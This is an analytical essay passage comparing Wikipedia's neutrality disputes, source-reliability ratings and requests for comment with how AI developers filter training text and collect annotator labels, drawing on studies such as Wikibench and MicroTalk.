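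The sample may also have made tagging look less effective than it is, because it included only articles still in dispute in 2013 and left out those where editors had resolved the problem and removed the banner. When the researchers dropped articles tagged for more than three years, the same nine lists still declined, but the fall in positive words shrank from 7.7 to 4.1 percent.

They also conclude that corrections do little to teach individual editors to write neutrally. That is a little too pessimistic, because the four word lists whose use did fall are the ones most closely connected with opinion. Hedges fell by about 3.9 percent in both analyses, but only the result for articles was statistically significant.

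Argument seems to have added little to the correction itself. In 1,216 cases, the corrected editor and the person who corrected them also interacted on a talk page around that time. Negative words fell more in these cases, but there was no clear difference on the other nine word lists. Pavalanathan and colleagues suggest that articles improve because the banner attracts volunteers who specialise in cleaning up text. The editor who wrote the biased passage may never notice the change. This fits Greenstein and colleagues' finding that individual editors moderate their writing only slightly.

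### A neutral tone can hide an unfair balance

Word lists can't detect whether an article gives each view its due weight. Suppose the article on the voter identification law reports that several civil rights groups criticized it, and an editor deletes that passage. The article's share of negative words would fall, because "criticize" is on the list. The measure would count the deletion as an improvement even if the groups' objections were prominent in every reliable source.

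Some changes of wording can also improve an article's score while making it less neutral. "Opponents claim that the law reduces turnout" scores worse than "The law reduces turnout" because it contains a listed word, "claim". But the second sentence presents a disputed statement as fact, which the neutrality rule forbids.

To test due weight, researchers could give raters the versions of each article from before and after a request for comment, along with the reliable sources on the subject. The raters would judge which version represented the sources more fairly, without knowing which came first. This would be much slower than counting words, but it would test what the neutrality rule requires.

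### A third of requests for comment go stale

Jane Im led a 2018 study of how requests for comment end. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019), a doctoral thesis by one of Im's co-authors, describes the study in full. The researchers collected 7,316 requests from the English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017 and could determine the outcome of 7,087.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
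|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor wrote a formal closure | 4,086 | 57.7% |
| Someone ended the request informally | 672 | 9.5% |
| The request went stale and the bot removed the notice | 2,329 | 32.9% |

About 42 percent of the requests therefore never had a formal closure, but some didn't need one, because the person who opened the request may have withdrawn it or everyone may have agreed. A few of the stale requests were probably settled too, because participants sometimes saw that they agreed and left without removing the notice.

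The process attracts outsiders. On average, a request drew about 12 participants, 56.5 percent of whom had never edited that talk page before. Getting someone to make the decision is harder. Requests that received a formal closure took about 46 days on average, including 17 days of waiting after the last comment.

To find out why requests fail, the researchers read 40 that were never closed. In 14, participants complained about the person who opened the request, for example for writing a vague or slanted question. Four had too much bickering, and in another four the answer was so obvious that a closure seemed unnecessary. Nobody had commented on the problem in the remaining 18, and the researchers suspect that outsiders weren't interested.

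They also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. Six said they lacked the expertise some topics require, and six said some discussions were too complicated to understand. Three left the most contentious discussions to closers with more authority. Closers also have personal reasons to avoid a dispute. One had settled a fight between two large factions, and opponents brought it up when that closer later applied for a role on the site. If other closers are equally cautious, the disputes that most need an outside decision may be among the least likely to get one.

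### Persistence, numbers and fatigue

A stale request usually leaves the article as it was, including any slant it already had. This favors whoever prefers the existing text. Bob can keep Alice's sentence out by preventing agreement, even if he persuades nobody that it is wrong, while Alice has to keep the discussion going until other editors agree with her.

Cho and colleagues cite Dariusz Jemielniak, a researcher and active Wikipedian, who observed that when neither the rules nor the sources favour one side, the side that stays in the discussion longest wins. Some editors on the losing side then leave Wikipedia. Long threads also discourage neutral editors, who would have to read everything before they could help. This is one observer's account, and it doesn't show how many disputes end this way.

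Having more editors helps a camp in a dispute, as persistence does. Researchers found that on articles about the colonial histories of Algeria and Gran Colombia, the camp with more editors was more likely to delete the other camp's text. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared 40 controversial English articles with 40 uncontroversial ones. The controversial articles had more disputes over sources, and small groups of editors dominated their discussions more often.

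Even polite discussions can fail to reach consensus. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) examines Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It found little open hostility, but 62 percent of controversial discussions closed without consensus. A quarter of the participants in these controversies made legitimate arguments but didn't engage with the rest of the discussion.

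Disputes also take a lot of time to read. The Signpost's *What is Wikipedia?* (2025) counted 118 threads on central discussion pages that had reached 50 kilobytes, or about 50,000 characters, by mid-July of that year. Editors with jobs and families can't follow many of these, so the people who decide may differ from the wider community in ways unrelated to the quality of their arguments.

### What the procedure needs in order to work

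Wikipedia's procedure relies on a public record because a closer who wasn't present has to judge the discussion from what people wrote. So agreements that editors reach by email or on another site don't count. An annotator's private score would give a closer almost nothing to judge.

A dispute procedure also needs a default for when nobody agrees. Wikipedia editors can usually return to the earlier text, but a new training example has no earlier label. A developer can leave the example out, as NVIDIA did when its annotators disagreed too much, but then the model learns nothing from it about handling the dispute.

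People who think a closer got it wrong need a way to appeal. On Wikipedia they can question the closer, ask administrators to review the decision, or open a new request later. A list that two editors maintain by hand contains 80 reviews of closures between 2011 and mid-2017. Reviewers upheld 40 percent of the decisions, and 25 percent were withdrawn, overturned or reopened. Reviews are rare, but they changed enough decisions to be worth having.

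Finally, the procedure needs people with time. Closers told the researchers that their most complicated cases took several hours, sometimes spread over several days, and Zhang said in MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* that too few people were willing to do the work. English Wikipedia opened about 87 requests for comment a month during the study. If NVIDIA had sent 5 percent of its 40,000 pairs of answers through the same process, it would have had 2,000 disputes to settle, about as many as Wikipedia's volunteers would open in almost two years at that rate.

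## Can rules about sources settle disputes, in an encyclopedia or in training data?

Rules about sources can settle many factual disputes, because people who disagree about politics can still check what a publication says. The rules work less well when people disagree about which publications to trust or which true statements deserve space. AI developers who filter training text also decide whose writing to trust, but they judge it mostly by how it reads, and outsiders have no forum to object.

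Under a sourcing rule, editors ask who has published a claim rather than whether it is true. Suppose Bob wants the article on the voter identification law to say that fraud at polling places is common, and Alice thinks this is false. Bob has to produce a publication that both of them can read. If he finds only a personal blog, the sentence stays out, even though he still believes it. If he finds a newspaper report of three convictions, the article can mention them, and both editors can accept that the newspaper reported them. The rule only helps if they also agree that the newspaper is reliable.

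### How editors rate an outlet

In 2018, English Wikipedia's editors set up a "perennial sources" list because they kept arguing about the same outlets. The list summarises past arguments and sorts outlets into five groups.

| Rating | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it for facts | The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Nation |
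| Marginally reliable, or no consensus | It depends on the statement | National Review, Salon, China Daily |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about a living person | The Federalist, The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They may not use it as evidence for facts, with narrow exceptions | Daily Mail, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it, usually because people have spammed them | Infowars, Natural News |

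Deprecation is a partial ban. Under Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors can cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site, for its own opinions but not for facts. Bob could therefore quote a deprecated outlet's editorial in favour of the law if the editorial mattered to the story, but he couldn't use the outlet's figures on fraud.

Ratings come from discussions on a public noticeboard, some of them formal requests for comment. An outlet normally qualifies for the list after two significant discussions or one uninterrupted request for comment. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources talk page, only two editors need to comment on reliability for a discussion to count as significant if the outlet's name is in the heading. Under Wikipedia's perennial sources instructions, any editor may then update the list, but only to summarise what others have already argued.

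In December 2024 an editor asked on the talk page why the list rated the German tabloid Bild as unreliable after only three small discussions. Another editor replied that the German Press Council had reprimanded Bild 26 times in 2021. The first editor answered, reasonably, that breaches of personal privacy have no bearing on accuracy. The second editor then opened a request for comment.

Ratings can also depend on the topic or the date. Editors had considered The Straits Times generally reliable except where Singapore's government was involved, though The Signpost reported in 2025 that they wanted to reconsider it. They rate the technology site CNET separately for three periods, and consider it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. In June 2024, after a discussion among 120 editors, they downgraded the Anti-Defamation League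 on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict but still considered it generally reliable on American extremism. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision.

Editors disagree about whether Wikipedia's list of source ratings does more good than harm. On its talk page, one complained that it had turned into a register of "approved and unapproved sources", and another said that people used it as an excuse to remove citations to deprecated sources from every article that contained them. A defender called the ratings rough gauges of opinion that save time, and said Wikipedia's sourcing had improved dramatically since editors began using them.

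### The dispute over CBS News

An outlet can change after editors have rated it. In autumn 2025 David Ellison, the new controlling owner of Paramount, hired Bari Weiss to reshape its CBS News division. Michigan Public (2026) describes Weiss as a former conservative opinion writer and editor at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Liberal critics allege, and Weiss denies, that she is doing the bidding of owners who are allied with President Trump and want his approval for a takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery.

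When Tony Dokoupil took over as CBS's evening anchor, he told viewers that the press had given too much weight to academics and elites. *Wikipedia Editors Debate* (2026), a post on The Wikipedia Flood, a blog that accuses Wikipedia of anti-Israel bias, quotes some of the editors' reaction. An administrator with 20 years on Wikipedia worried that CBS might start to disregard experts, but wrote that editors could take no action until they saw its actual reporting. In late June another editor started a discussion of the network's reliability, which became a request for comment on CBS News "under Bari Weiss". It was still inconclusive on 6 August.

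The administrator's caution fits Wikipedia's distinction between bias and reliability. If CBS covers more stories that interest conservatives and gets them right, its slant has changed but its rating should stay the same. If it publishes false reports and leaves them uncorrected, its rating should fall, whoever is in charge. Naming Weiss in the question makes it harder to separate bias from reliability, because it invites editors to give their opinion of her. A better question would give only a date. Editors could then count the serious errors CBS made before and after that date, and compare the change with that at other networks over the same months.

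The Wikipedia Flood calls the discussion a double standard and says Al Jazeera would never face similar scrutiny. It offers no evidence for this, but the noticeboard's archives are public, so anyone could check how often editors have challenged each outlet and whether similar errors have led to similar ratings.

### What changed after editors tightened the rules

Editors act on the ratings. Johnson and colleagues report that once editors have judged a source unreliable, the median time it remains in an article falls to a third of what it was.

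*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova and colleagues, 2023) found that, among sentences that needed a citation, the share without one fell by 20 percentage points in a decade, and more than half now have one. Sources that editors had deprecated or blacklisted made up less than 1 percent of references throughout.

These figures are evidence that editors follow the sourcing rules, but not that articles became fairer. An editor who removes a citation to the *Daily Mail* may keep the sentence and cite another newspaper. An article can also have a citation after every sentence and still omit one side's best evidence. Banned outlets supply so few references that most of any slant that comes from sources must come from the permitted ones, though banned outlets would presumably supply a larger share without the bans.

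The permitted sources seem to lean liberal. Yang and Colavizza, in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, analysed nearly 30 million citations in the English edition and found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news outlets that editors cite. The lean remained after they accounted for the outlets' factual reliability, so editors avoiding inaccurate conservative outlets doesn't fully explain it. But most of the citations had no political rating, and a citation is only indirect evidence of what an article says.

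### Does the argument just move to the sources?

The main objection to sourcing rules is that they move a political dispute to the choice of sources without settling it. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an article in the online magazine Pirate Wires, makes this objection, arguing that verifiability is Wikipedia's most important policy and that a great deal therefore depends on which outlets editors call reliable. It describes their sorting of the mainstream media as revealing. The worry, as in Sanger's complaint about "reliable" sources, is that Wikipedia articles inherit the slant of the outlets editors trust.

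Some of the ratings support this objection. Editors rate *The Nation*, which is openly left-wing, as generally reliable, but *National Review*, which is openly conservative, as only marginally reliable. They have also deprecated left-wing sites, including Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and they accept conservative newspapers such as *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph*. So they don't reject outlets just for being conservative, though they may hold them to a higher standard. The choice of sources also differs between language editions. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English editors have deprecated.

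Judging sources can also become circular. Editors often judge an outlet by whether its reports match those of outlets they already trust. This works if the trusted outlets are right, but if they all missed a story that a distrusted outlet got right, that outlet will look unreliable because no trusted outlet reported the same thing.

Defenders reply that anyone can open a cited article, read the archived debate over its source's rating, and start a new debate if they disagree. This is an advantage over asking people to trust an editor's judgment. Editors have also changed their minds in public. In 2010 they considered Fox News biased but generally reliable. They withdrew that rating for politics and science in 2020, and by June 2024 they considered it generally unreliable on both.

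But the same editors hear the appeal, so a public process doesn't guarantee a fair result. An outside test would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly sample factual claims from The Nation and National Review, remove anything identifying the magazine, and have people from both parties check the claims against court records, official statistics and other original documents. If the two magazines had similar error rates, editors would struggle to defend rating them differently.

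### How quality filters choose training text

AI developers also have to decide which writing to trust, but they can't debate every website. Most of the available text comes from automated copies of the web, which contain a lot of spam and broken pages. Developers therefore use quality filters, programs that score each page and keep or discard it.

OpenAI described an influential filter in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), its paper on GPT-3. It trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary web pages from a reference collection made up of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. A page that resembled the reference collection got a score near 1, and one that didn't got a score near 0. OpenAI then kept pages partly at random, so that some unusual ones would survive. Its formula implies that

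chance of keeping a page = 1 ÷ (2 − score)⁹

A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of being included, compared with about 3 percent at 0.5 and 0.3 percent at 0.1.

The filter favoured writing that resembled writing OpenAI already liked, without checking whether a page was true or who had published it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The rebuilt version gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

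For the voter identification law, such a filter would probably keep a law professor's essay and drop a poll worker's forum post. The post might describe a citizen officials turned away or a man who tried to vote twice, so the filter doesn't directly favour either party. But if one party's supporters more often write like academics and journalists, the training data will contain more of their arguments.

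Some newer filters use a language model to rate pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, Penedo and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 rate a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those ratings. They used the classifier to select 1.3 trillion of about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. This filter depends more on a page's content than OpenAI's did, but it still doesn't require evidence for the page's claims, and any bias in Llama 3's ratings affects which pages later models are trained on.

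A developer could instead filter by publisher, perhaps with Wikipedia's list. This would be easier to explain than a style score, and outsiders could contest it if the developer published the list. However, it would be much stricter than Wikipedia's rule, because editors may still cite a deprecated site for its opinions, while a filter keeps or drops the whole document. Training without such sites would give a model less information about what their readers believe, and the model might describe those readers only in their critics' words.

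### What 125 accurate edits can do

Developers usually keep Wikipedia when they filter training data, and often give it extra weight, so advocates can get material into training data by editing its articles. The volunteer group Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds sourced material on animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and institutions. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck examined 125 of the group's edits to 115 pages, including those on McDonald's and Senator Dianne Feinstein.

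They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what policy the supermarket Aldi has, and 90 other questions about the same organisations and people, such as how many stores Aldi has. They then ran three tests on small versions of Llama.

The first test used TrackStar, a method that estimates which training documents influence a model's answers. Training on a document changes a model's internal settings in a particular direction, and TrackStar compares this change with the one produced by training on a question and its answer. If the two are similar, the document should affect how the model handles the question. Brazilek and colleagues paired 36 of the edits with 36 other sections from the same articles. For animal welfare questions, the edits made up 68 percent of the five most influential documents, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For the other questions, they made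 up about half.

For the second test, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on 118 of the edited texts and 118 unrelated Wikipedia articles. They then used a method called MAGIC to estimate how the model's predictions would have changed without each document. On animal welfare questions, the ten most influential documents were all edited texts in each of five training runs, which presented the documents in different orders. On the other questions, about five of the top ten were edited texts.

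In the third test, they trained one copy of the model on the edits and another on the unrelated articles, then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 11.9 | 15.5 |
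| After training on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| After training on unrelated articles | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each copy got much better at predicting the text it had trained on and about 4 percent worse at the other.

The tests show that a model learns about animal welfare from text about animal welfare. The study's subtitle, *How Wikipedia advocacy shapes LLM values*, suggests more than this. None of the tests checked whether a chatbot became more sympathetic to animals or more critical of a company, and Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not conversation. Accurate text on egg production from a farmers' association might have scored just as well. The researchers suggest a similar comparison, using animal welfare material that the group didn't write.

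The tests also can't show how much the edits matter in full training. In the second test, the edits were half of the documents. If each of the 125 edits is 200 words long, they total around 33,000 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the edits would make up roughly two billionths of the total. Even if training repeated them five times, their share would be about one part in 100 million.

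Brazilek and colleagues expect the effect in the largest models to be only two to five times weaker than in their tests. They reason that developers give Wikipedia extra weight, that larger models remember more, and that news reports and company statements repeat the same facts. But this repetition also weakens their case, because if a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens is widely reported online, a model would probably learn about it without the edit. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models on a realistic mix of text, one with the edits and one without, and having people compare their answers without knowing which model gave which.

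The study is more useful for showing a limit of sourcing rules. Each edit could be accurate, neutral in tone and properly cited, and together the edits would still give one subject more space across 115 articles. The verifiability rule can't prevent this, because it applies to one statement at a time. The due weight rule could, but an editor would have to know how much of the reliable coverage of each company is about hens, which few people will check for one article, let alone 115.

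The edits might also make an article fairer, for example by adding a welfare controversy that newspapers had covered widely but an article on a restaurant chain had left out. But any organised group can do the same. Supporters of voter identification laws could add each documented fraud conviction to the article on the county where it happened, and opponents could add each case of officials turning away an eligible voter. Readers and models would then learn more about the cases added by whichever group had more volunteers.

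Strict sourcing may even make such edits more effective, because editors who have to back up every sentence tend to write specific claims. The edits that consistently ranked near the top contained specific commitments, organisations and dates, such as a New Zealand supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027, rather than short statements of a politician's position.

### A source for every label

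Annotators could also work under a sourcing rule. In the running example, they compare answer A, which gives equal space to supporters and opponents of a voter identification law, with answer B, which summarises research on fraud and turnout. In NVIDIA's project, an annotator could have written only "B is more factual". Under a sourcing rule, the annotator would have to identify each factual claim that affected the score, name a source, and copy the passage that supports or contradicts it.

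| Statement in an answer | What the annotator would have to find | What the source can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The state convicted three people of impersonating voters | Court records or an official count | Whether the number is right |
| Most studies find little effect on turnout | A recent review of the research, not one convenient study | Whether the summary is fair, if the review is |
| Turnout fell after the law, with a hint that the law was the cause | A study that tested the connection | Whether anyone has shown a cause |
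| Preventing fraud matters more than making voting easy | Someone who holds this view | Who believes it, but not whether they are right |

The developer would also need a rule on acceptable sources, which would raise the same arguments as on Wikipedia's noticeboard. The Heritage Foundation, for example, keeps a database of election fraud cases that supporters of these laws often cite, but English Wikipedia has deprecated and blacklisted Heritage. If the developer copied Wikipedia's list, conservative annotators would lose a familiar source and might reasonably complain. A better rule would let them use the database to find cases but require them to cite the court records. Their opponents could then check the convictions without trusting Heritage.

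Checking factual claims takes time. If each answer contains four claims and each claim takes ten minutes to check, three annotators would need 80 minutes each for a pair of answers, or four hours in total. Checking all 40,000 pairs in NVIDIA's dataset would take 160,000 hours. A developer could reduce that time by requiring sources only for political questions on which annotators disagree, and by having one person collect the evidence for the others to check.

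Sources are most useful when annotators disagree about a fact. If an annotator marks a response down because "the law obviously cut turnout", but a good review of the research found little effect, the developer has a reason to reject that label even if most annotators agree with it. The annotator can also change the score without giving up any political belief.

Rules about sources are much less useful for value judgments. Two annotators may accept the same figures on fraud and turnout and still disagree about how many eligible voters a state may inconvenience to stop one illegal vote. Philosophers and politicians have defended a wide range of answers, so each annotator can cite a respectable source. A Wikipedia editor can report both views and say who holds them. Annotators can check whether an answer does the same, and mark it down if it presents one side's priorities as fact. But when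 two answers attribute the opinions correctly and differ only in how much space they give each one, annotators can't use citations to decide which answer is better.

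## Do labels improve when annotators can discuss them?

Discussion makes labels more accurate on hard questions that have a right answer, and it helps annotators find gaps in their instructions. The main experiments used tasks such as spotting vandalism, not political labeling, so it is unknown whether discussion would make political labels more neutral. Discussion costs far more than a vote, though developers could limit the cost by having annotators discuss only the items they disagree on.

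### Wikipedia editors label their own data

The most direct trial of letting annotators discuss labels took place on Wikipedia. Volunteers called patrollers check recent edits for vandalism, with help from AI models that estimate whether an edit damages an article. Many of the labels for these models came from a separate website called Wikilabels, where one volunteer judged each edit alone. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that lets volunteers discuss and revise labels, much as they do Wikipedia articles.

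Suppose Alice is patrolling and opens an edit to the article on a voter identification law. She uses a panel on the page to answer whether the edit damaged the article and whether the editor acted in good faith. She can also add a note or mark her answers as low confidence. Her answers become her individual label, which nobody else can change. If she is the first to judge the edit, they also become its primary label, which should record the community's view and which anyone can change.

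If Bob gives a different answer, Wikibench suggests a discussion. Each edit has a page listing everyone's labels and notes, with a talk page attached. Bob can change the primary label immediately or discuss it first. The system never sets the primary label by majority, because Wikipedia's editors don't accept a poll as a substitute for discussion. Another page lists the whole dataset, highlights the most disputed items, and contains the label definitions, which editors can rewrite.

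Twelve editors of the English Wikipedia used the system for a week. Kuo and colleagues offered each of them $150 and asked for at least 10 labels and three discussions a day on five days. All twelve submitted more than the required 50 labels, and half submitted more than 150. Together they labelled 757 edits.

Of the edits added while all twelve participants were active, 79 percent received labels from at least two people. Across the whole dataset, only 57 percent did, because some edits were added after participants had begun to finish. The other 43 percent had only one person's label, much as under the old system.

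One participant sometimes knew something another didn't. For example, one saw no harm in an edit that added a picture of a coffee product, but agreed that it was damaging after a participant from Singapore noted that the picture included a company logo and so violated copyright.

Kuo and colleagues compared the new labels with the old ones from Wikilabels on 90 edits, deliberately including many that were ambiguous or disputed. The old and new labels differed on 33 edits. Five other editors, who saw neither set of labels, discussed these 33 and agreed on their own labels, which matched the new ones more often than the old.

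This result favours Wikibench but doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. At least two people had judged each of the 90 edits in Wikibench, compared with one in Wikilabels, so the second opinion alone might explain the result. A stricter test would have some editors vote on the edits without talking and others discuss them, then ask a new panel which labels were better.

### Why past reverts make poor labels

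Developers can avoid labelling by using records of past behaviour instead. The Wikimedia Foundation trained its older system, ORES, on volunteers' labels, but trained the intended replacement, Revert-Risk, on records of which edits other editors had reverted. According to its documentation, Revert-Risk predicted reverts better than ORES in almost all scenarios.

Kuo and colleagues tested both models on the Wikibench dataset, treating its primary labels on damage as correct. The ranking reversed, with ORES scoring 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen damaging edit as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

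Both rankings can be correct, because predicting a revert is different from recognising damage. In one case, an editor removed vandalism and the vandal kept restoring it. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that someone would undo the repair, but a patroller relying on that prediction might have mistaken the repair for vandalism.

Reverts also depend on which side has more editors or more patience, so a model trained on them would learn which side won and any bias in how it won.

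Chatbot developers have similar records, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. A user might click it because an answer was fair, or because it agreed with the user about voter identification. Asking annotators which answer is more neutral doesn't guarantee a good label, but they are at least judging neutrality.

The comparison of the two models has limits. ORES had an advantage because it had learned from labels on the same question the participants answered. The dataset also contains only edits that patrollers chose to examine, and 61 percent were damaging, far more than in normal editing. The participants warned in a statement for the dataset that it wasn't a representative sample.

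Vandalism is also an easier subject than politics because patrollers mostly agree on what they are trying to prevent, even if they disagree about a particular edit. Editors who all want obscenities removed may still disagree about whether an article should mention a legislator's motives.

### Experiments with paid workers

An earlier paper, *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), tested argument among paid online workers, using Wikipedia's talk pages as a model. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a place. The official rules for this are complicated. For example, a national official counts as having lived in the country, but working in a place isn't enough to show that someone lived there. The system showed workers a written argument for the opposite answer, if it had one, and let them reconsider.

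In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), workers with opposite answers chatted live. They judged similar sentences and solved word puzzles with about seven to ten possible answers. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), workers discussed each case in writing in groups of three that included one dissenter. Each worker then chose a final label privately.

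| Experiment | Task | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drapeau and colleagues | 20 hard sentences about where people lived | 84% with arguments, 58% by majority vote | Same budget per sentence; 25 minutes per worker instead of 15 |
| Chen and colleagues | 23 hard sentences of the same kind | Up 16.7 points after live chat, 6.8 after one written argument | 225 seconds instead of 14; $0.50 per worker instead of $0.05 |
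| Chen and colleagues | Seven word puzzles | Up from 66.7% to 98.8% | 124 seconds per discussion |
| Schaekermann and colleagues | Sentences about where people lived or died | Improved only with discussion | $6 per worker for four sessions of about 15 minutes |

Adding voters wouldn't have closed the gap in the first experiment. The vote settled after three or four workers, often on the wrong answer, and its accuracy never passed 65 percent, even with a statistical method that gave reliable workers more weight. In a discussion, a correct minority can persuade the other workers instead of being outvoted.

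The 84 percent figure also depended on selecting workers. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer because of a bad argument as fixed a wrong one because of a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues therefore kept only workers who had written relatively complex justifications on practice questions. This filter worked for these sentences, but it could exclude sensible people who write plainly.

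Workers got some of the benefit without an opponent. In a separate test, workers who only answered were 59 percent accurate. Those who also had to justify and then reconsider their answers were 66 percent accurate before reconsidering and 71 percent after. Writing a reason may have made them think harder, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the extra work had driven away weaker workers. NVIDIA's annotators, who write a sentence or two about each score, may already get some of this benefit.

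Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether workers improved simply because they had a second chance. Some workers reconsidered their labels without any discussion, and others reconsidered after seeing how their group had voted. Neither set of workers improved detectably, though each had only about 25 people. Discussion was hard to organise because workers had to return at fixed times. About 22 percent of the main group didn't finish, and the researchers had to discard 110 of 418 discussion groups.

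In early trials of *Cicero*, workers persuaded each other more often when they referred to the guidelines. Chen and colleagues therefore rewrote the guidelines as five rules with short names, which workers used in 70 percent of discussions. Naming a rule didn't make agreement more likely, so workers seem to have needed an explanation of why the rule applied.

All these gains were measured on questions with a known right answer. Chen and colleagues checked with expert testers that each word puzzle had one best solution. Nobody can score a label on political neutrality this way without first deciding what neutrality requires.

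### Which disagreements can discussion resolve?

Schaekermann and colleagues also asked workers to judge whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Sarcasm has no official definition, and workers disagreed about it more than about where people had lived, but discussion was not significantly less likely to resolve those disagreements. Whether a disagreement was resolved depended more on the workers' reasons for disagreeing than on which task they were doing.

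| What workers blamed for the disagreement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence | The group was less likely to agree |
| Missing context | If the group agreed, it was more likely to be right |
| A lack of expertise | If the group agreed, it was more likely to be wrong |

In the earlier example of two answers about a voter identification law, answer A gives both sides equal space and answer B summarises the research. One annotator may prefer B without noticing that it implies a causal link that no study has found. Another annotator can point this out, and the two may quickly agree.

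The annotators may also disagree about whether B describes the research correctly. If neither knows the research, talking could leave them both confident and wrong, so they need a source or an expert. If one thinks neutrality means equal time and the other thinks it means following the evidence, they have found a gap in the guideline, but they may not learn which meaning the developer wants by discussing it.

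A discussion that ends without agreement can still show why one annotator gave a score of −2 and another gave +2. Wikibench also records annotators' confidence, which gives a rough indication of why they disagree. If they are unsure, the item is probably ambiguous, whereas confident annotators probably have a real difference of opinion. For example, participants disagreed about an edit that split a link in two. Some said it broke the style guide, while others thought it made the text easier to read and noted that the guide wasn't compulsory. The developer still needs an aggregation rule for cases like this.

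### When the definition is unclear

In Wikibench, the participants could change the label's definition themselves. Early in the week they disagreed about an edit that added links to a section where links already made up most of the text. One participant thought the extra links were damaging because they made the text harder to read. Another agreed that there were too many but didn't consider that damage. The original definition, which was only that the label showed whether an edit caused damage, didn't help settle the disagreement.

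After arguing about one edit, participants rewrote the definition of a damaging edit. They would compare the article before and after the edit, without asking what else the editor could have improved. If the article was neither better nor worse, the edit wasn't damaging. The new rule also applied to hundreds of other edits, which makes the time spent arguing about one easier to justify.

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argued in *Revolt* that writing complete guidelines in advance is often impractical, even for simple concepts. A developer who assumes that every unusual label is careless may reject the work of honest workers who were given vague instructions. *Revolt* instead collected workers' disagreements first and used them to find the unclear parts of a definition. *Working in Pairs* (2018) cites *Revolt* and *MicroTalk* as evidence that workers label more accurately after seeing other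 people's answers and arguments.

Wikimedia Commons, the image library that serves Wikipedia, had a tagging tool that used Google's image recognition software to suggest what a photograph "depicts". Volunteers accepted or skipped each suggestion, but they had no clear definition of "depicts" and no way to discuss individual tags. Yu and McDonald (2026), in *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*, studied 595 comments about the tool and interviewed 16 contributors to find out why it had a mixed reception and went offline in September 2023.

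Contributors had never agreed on what "depicts" meant. A photograph of a jumping spider could depict a jumping spider, an animal, or eyes, legs and a leaf. One contributor complained that people tagged a picture of a tree as depicting Seattle. Another recalled that someone had tagged a picture of the countryside as depicting "green" because the tool suggested it.

Contributors often chose a broad tag, hoping an expert would refine it later. But the tool treated each decision as final and gave them nowhere to explain a choice or ask for a review. Although 160 people complained about the tool on other pages, this didn't settle what any tag should be.

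A discussion page for each image might not have saved the tool, because Yu and McDonald also found that its suggestions were too general and that the tags did little to improve searches. Their evidence comes from people who had commented on the tool and probably had stronger opinions than most users. Still, it suggests that asking people to approve a machine's labels is a poor substitute for agreeing on what the labels mean.

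### Can paid annotators challenge the guideline?

Unlike most paid annotators, Wikibench's participants belonged to the community that would use the models and were invited by the researchers to shape the whole project. For example, they decided to exclude edits that administrators had later hidden from public view, because they wanted everyone to be able to inspect the data.

*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) says that commercial annotators usually receive their instructions from a small group of researchers or developers and treat them as indisputable. Discussion under these conditions can help annotators apply a guideline consistently, but it can't correct a slanted one. If the guideline defines neutrality as equal space, annotators may all choose the answer that gives each side equal space and never consider whether another answer is fairer.

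Gao and colleagues held workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news coverage of gender-related violence. At the first workshop, participants worked in English, Spanish and Portuguese. They discussed the work and continued labelling between sessions. The researchers wanted to use participants' knowledge and give them more control, and didn't set out to measure whether the labels became more accurate.

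Even in these workshops, participants couldn't pursue every difference. Gao and colleagues found that they had to limit how much context to consider, and describe working towards a "tactical consensus". The workshops drew on a network that several researchers had spent five years building, and the participants shared a concern about violence against women. People on opposite sides of a dispute over voting laws would have less reason to trust each other or the organisers.

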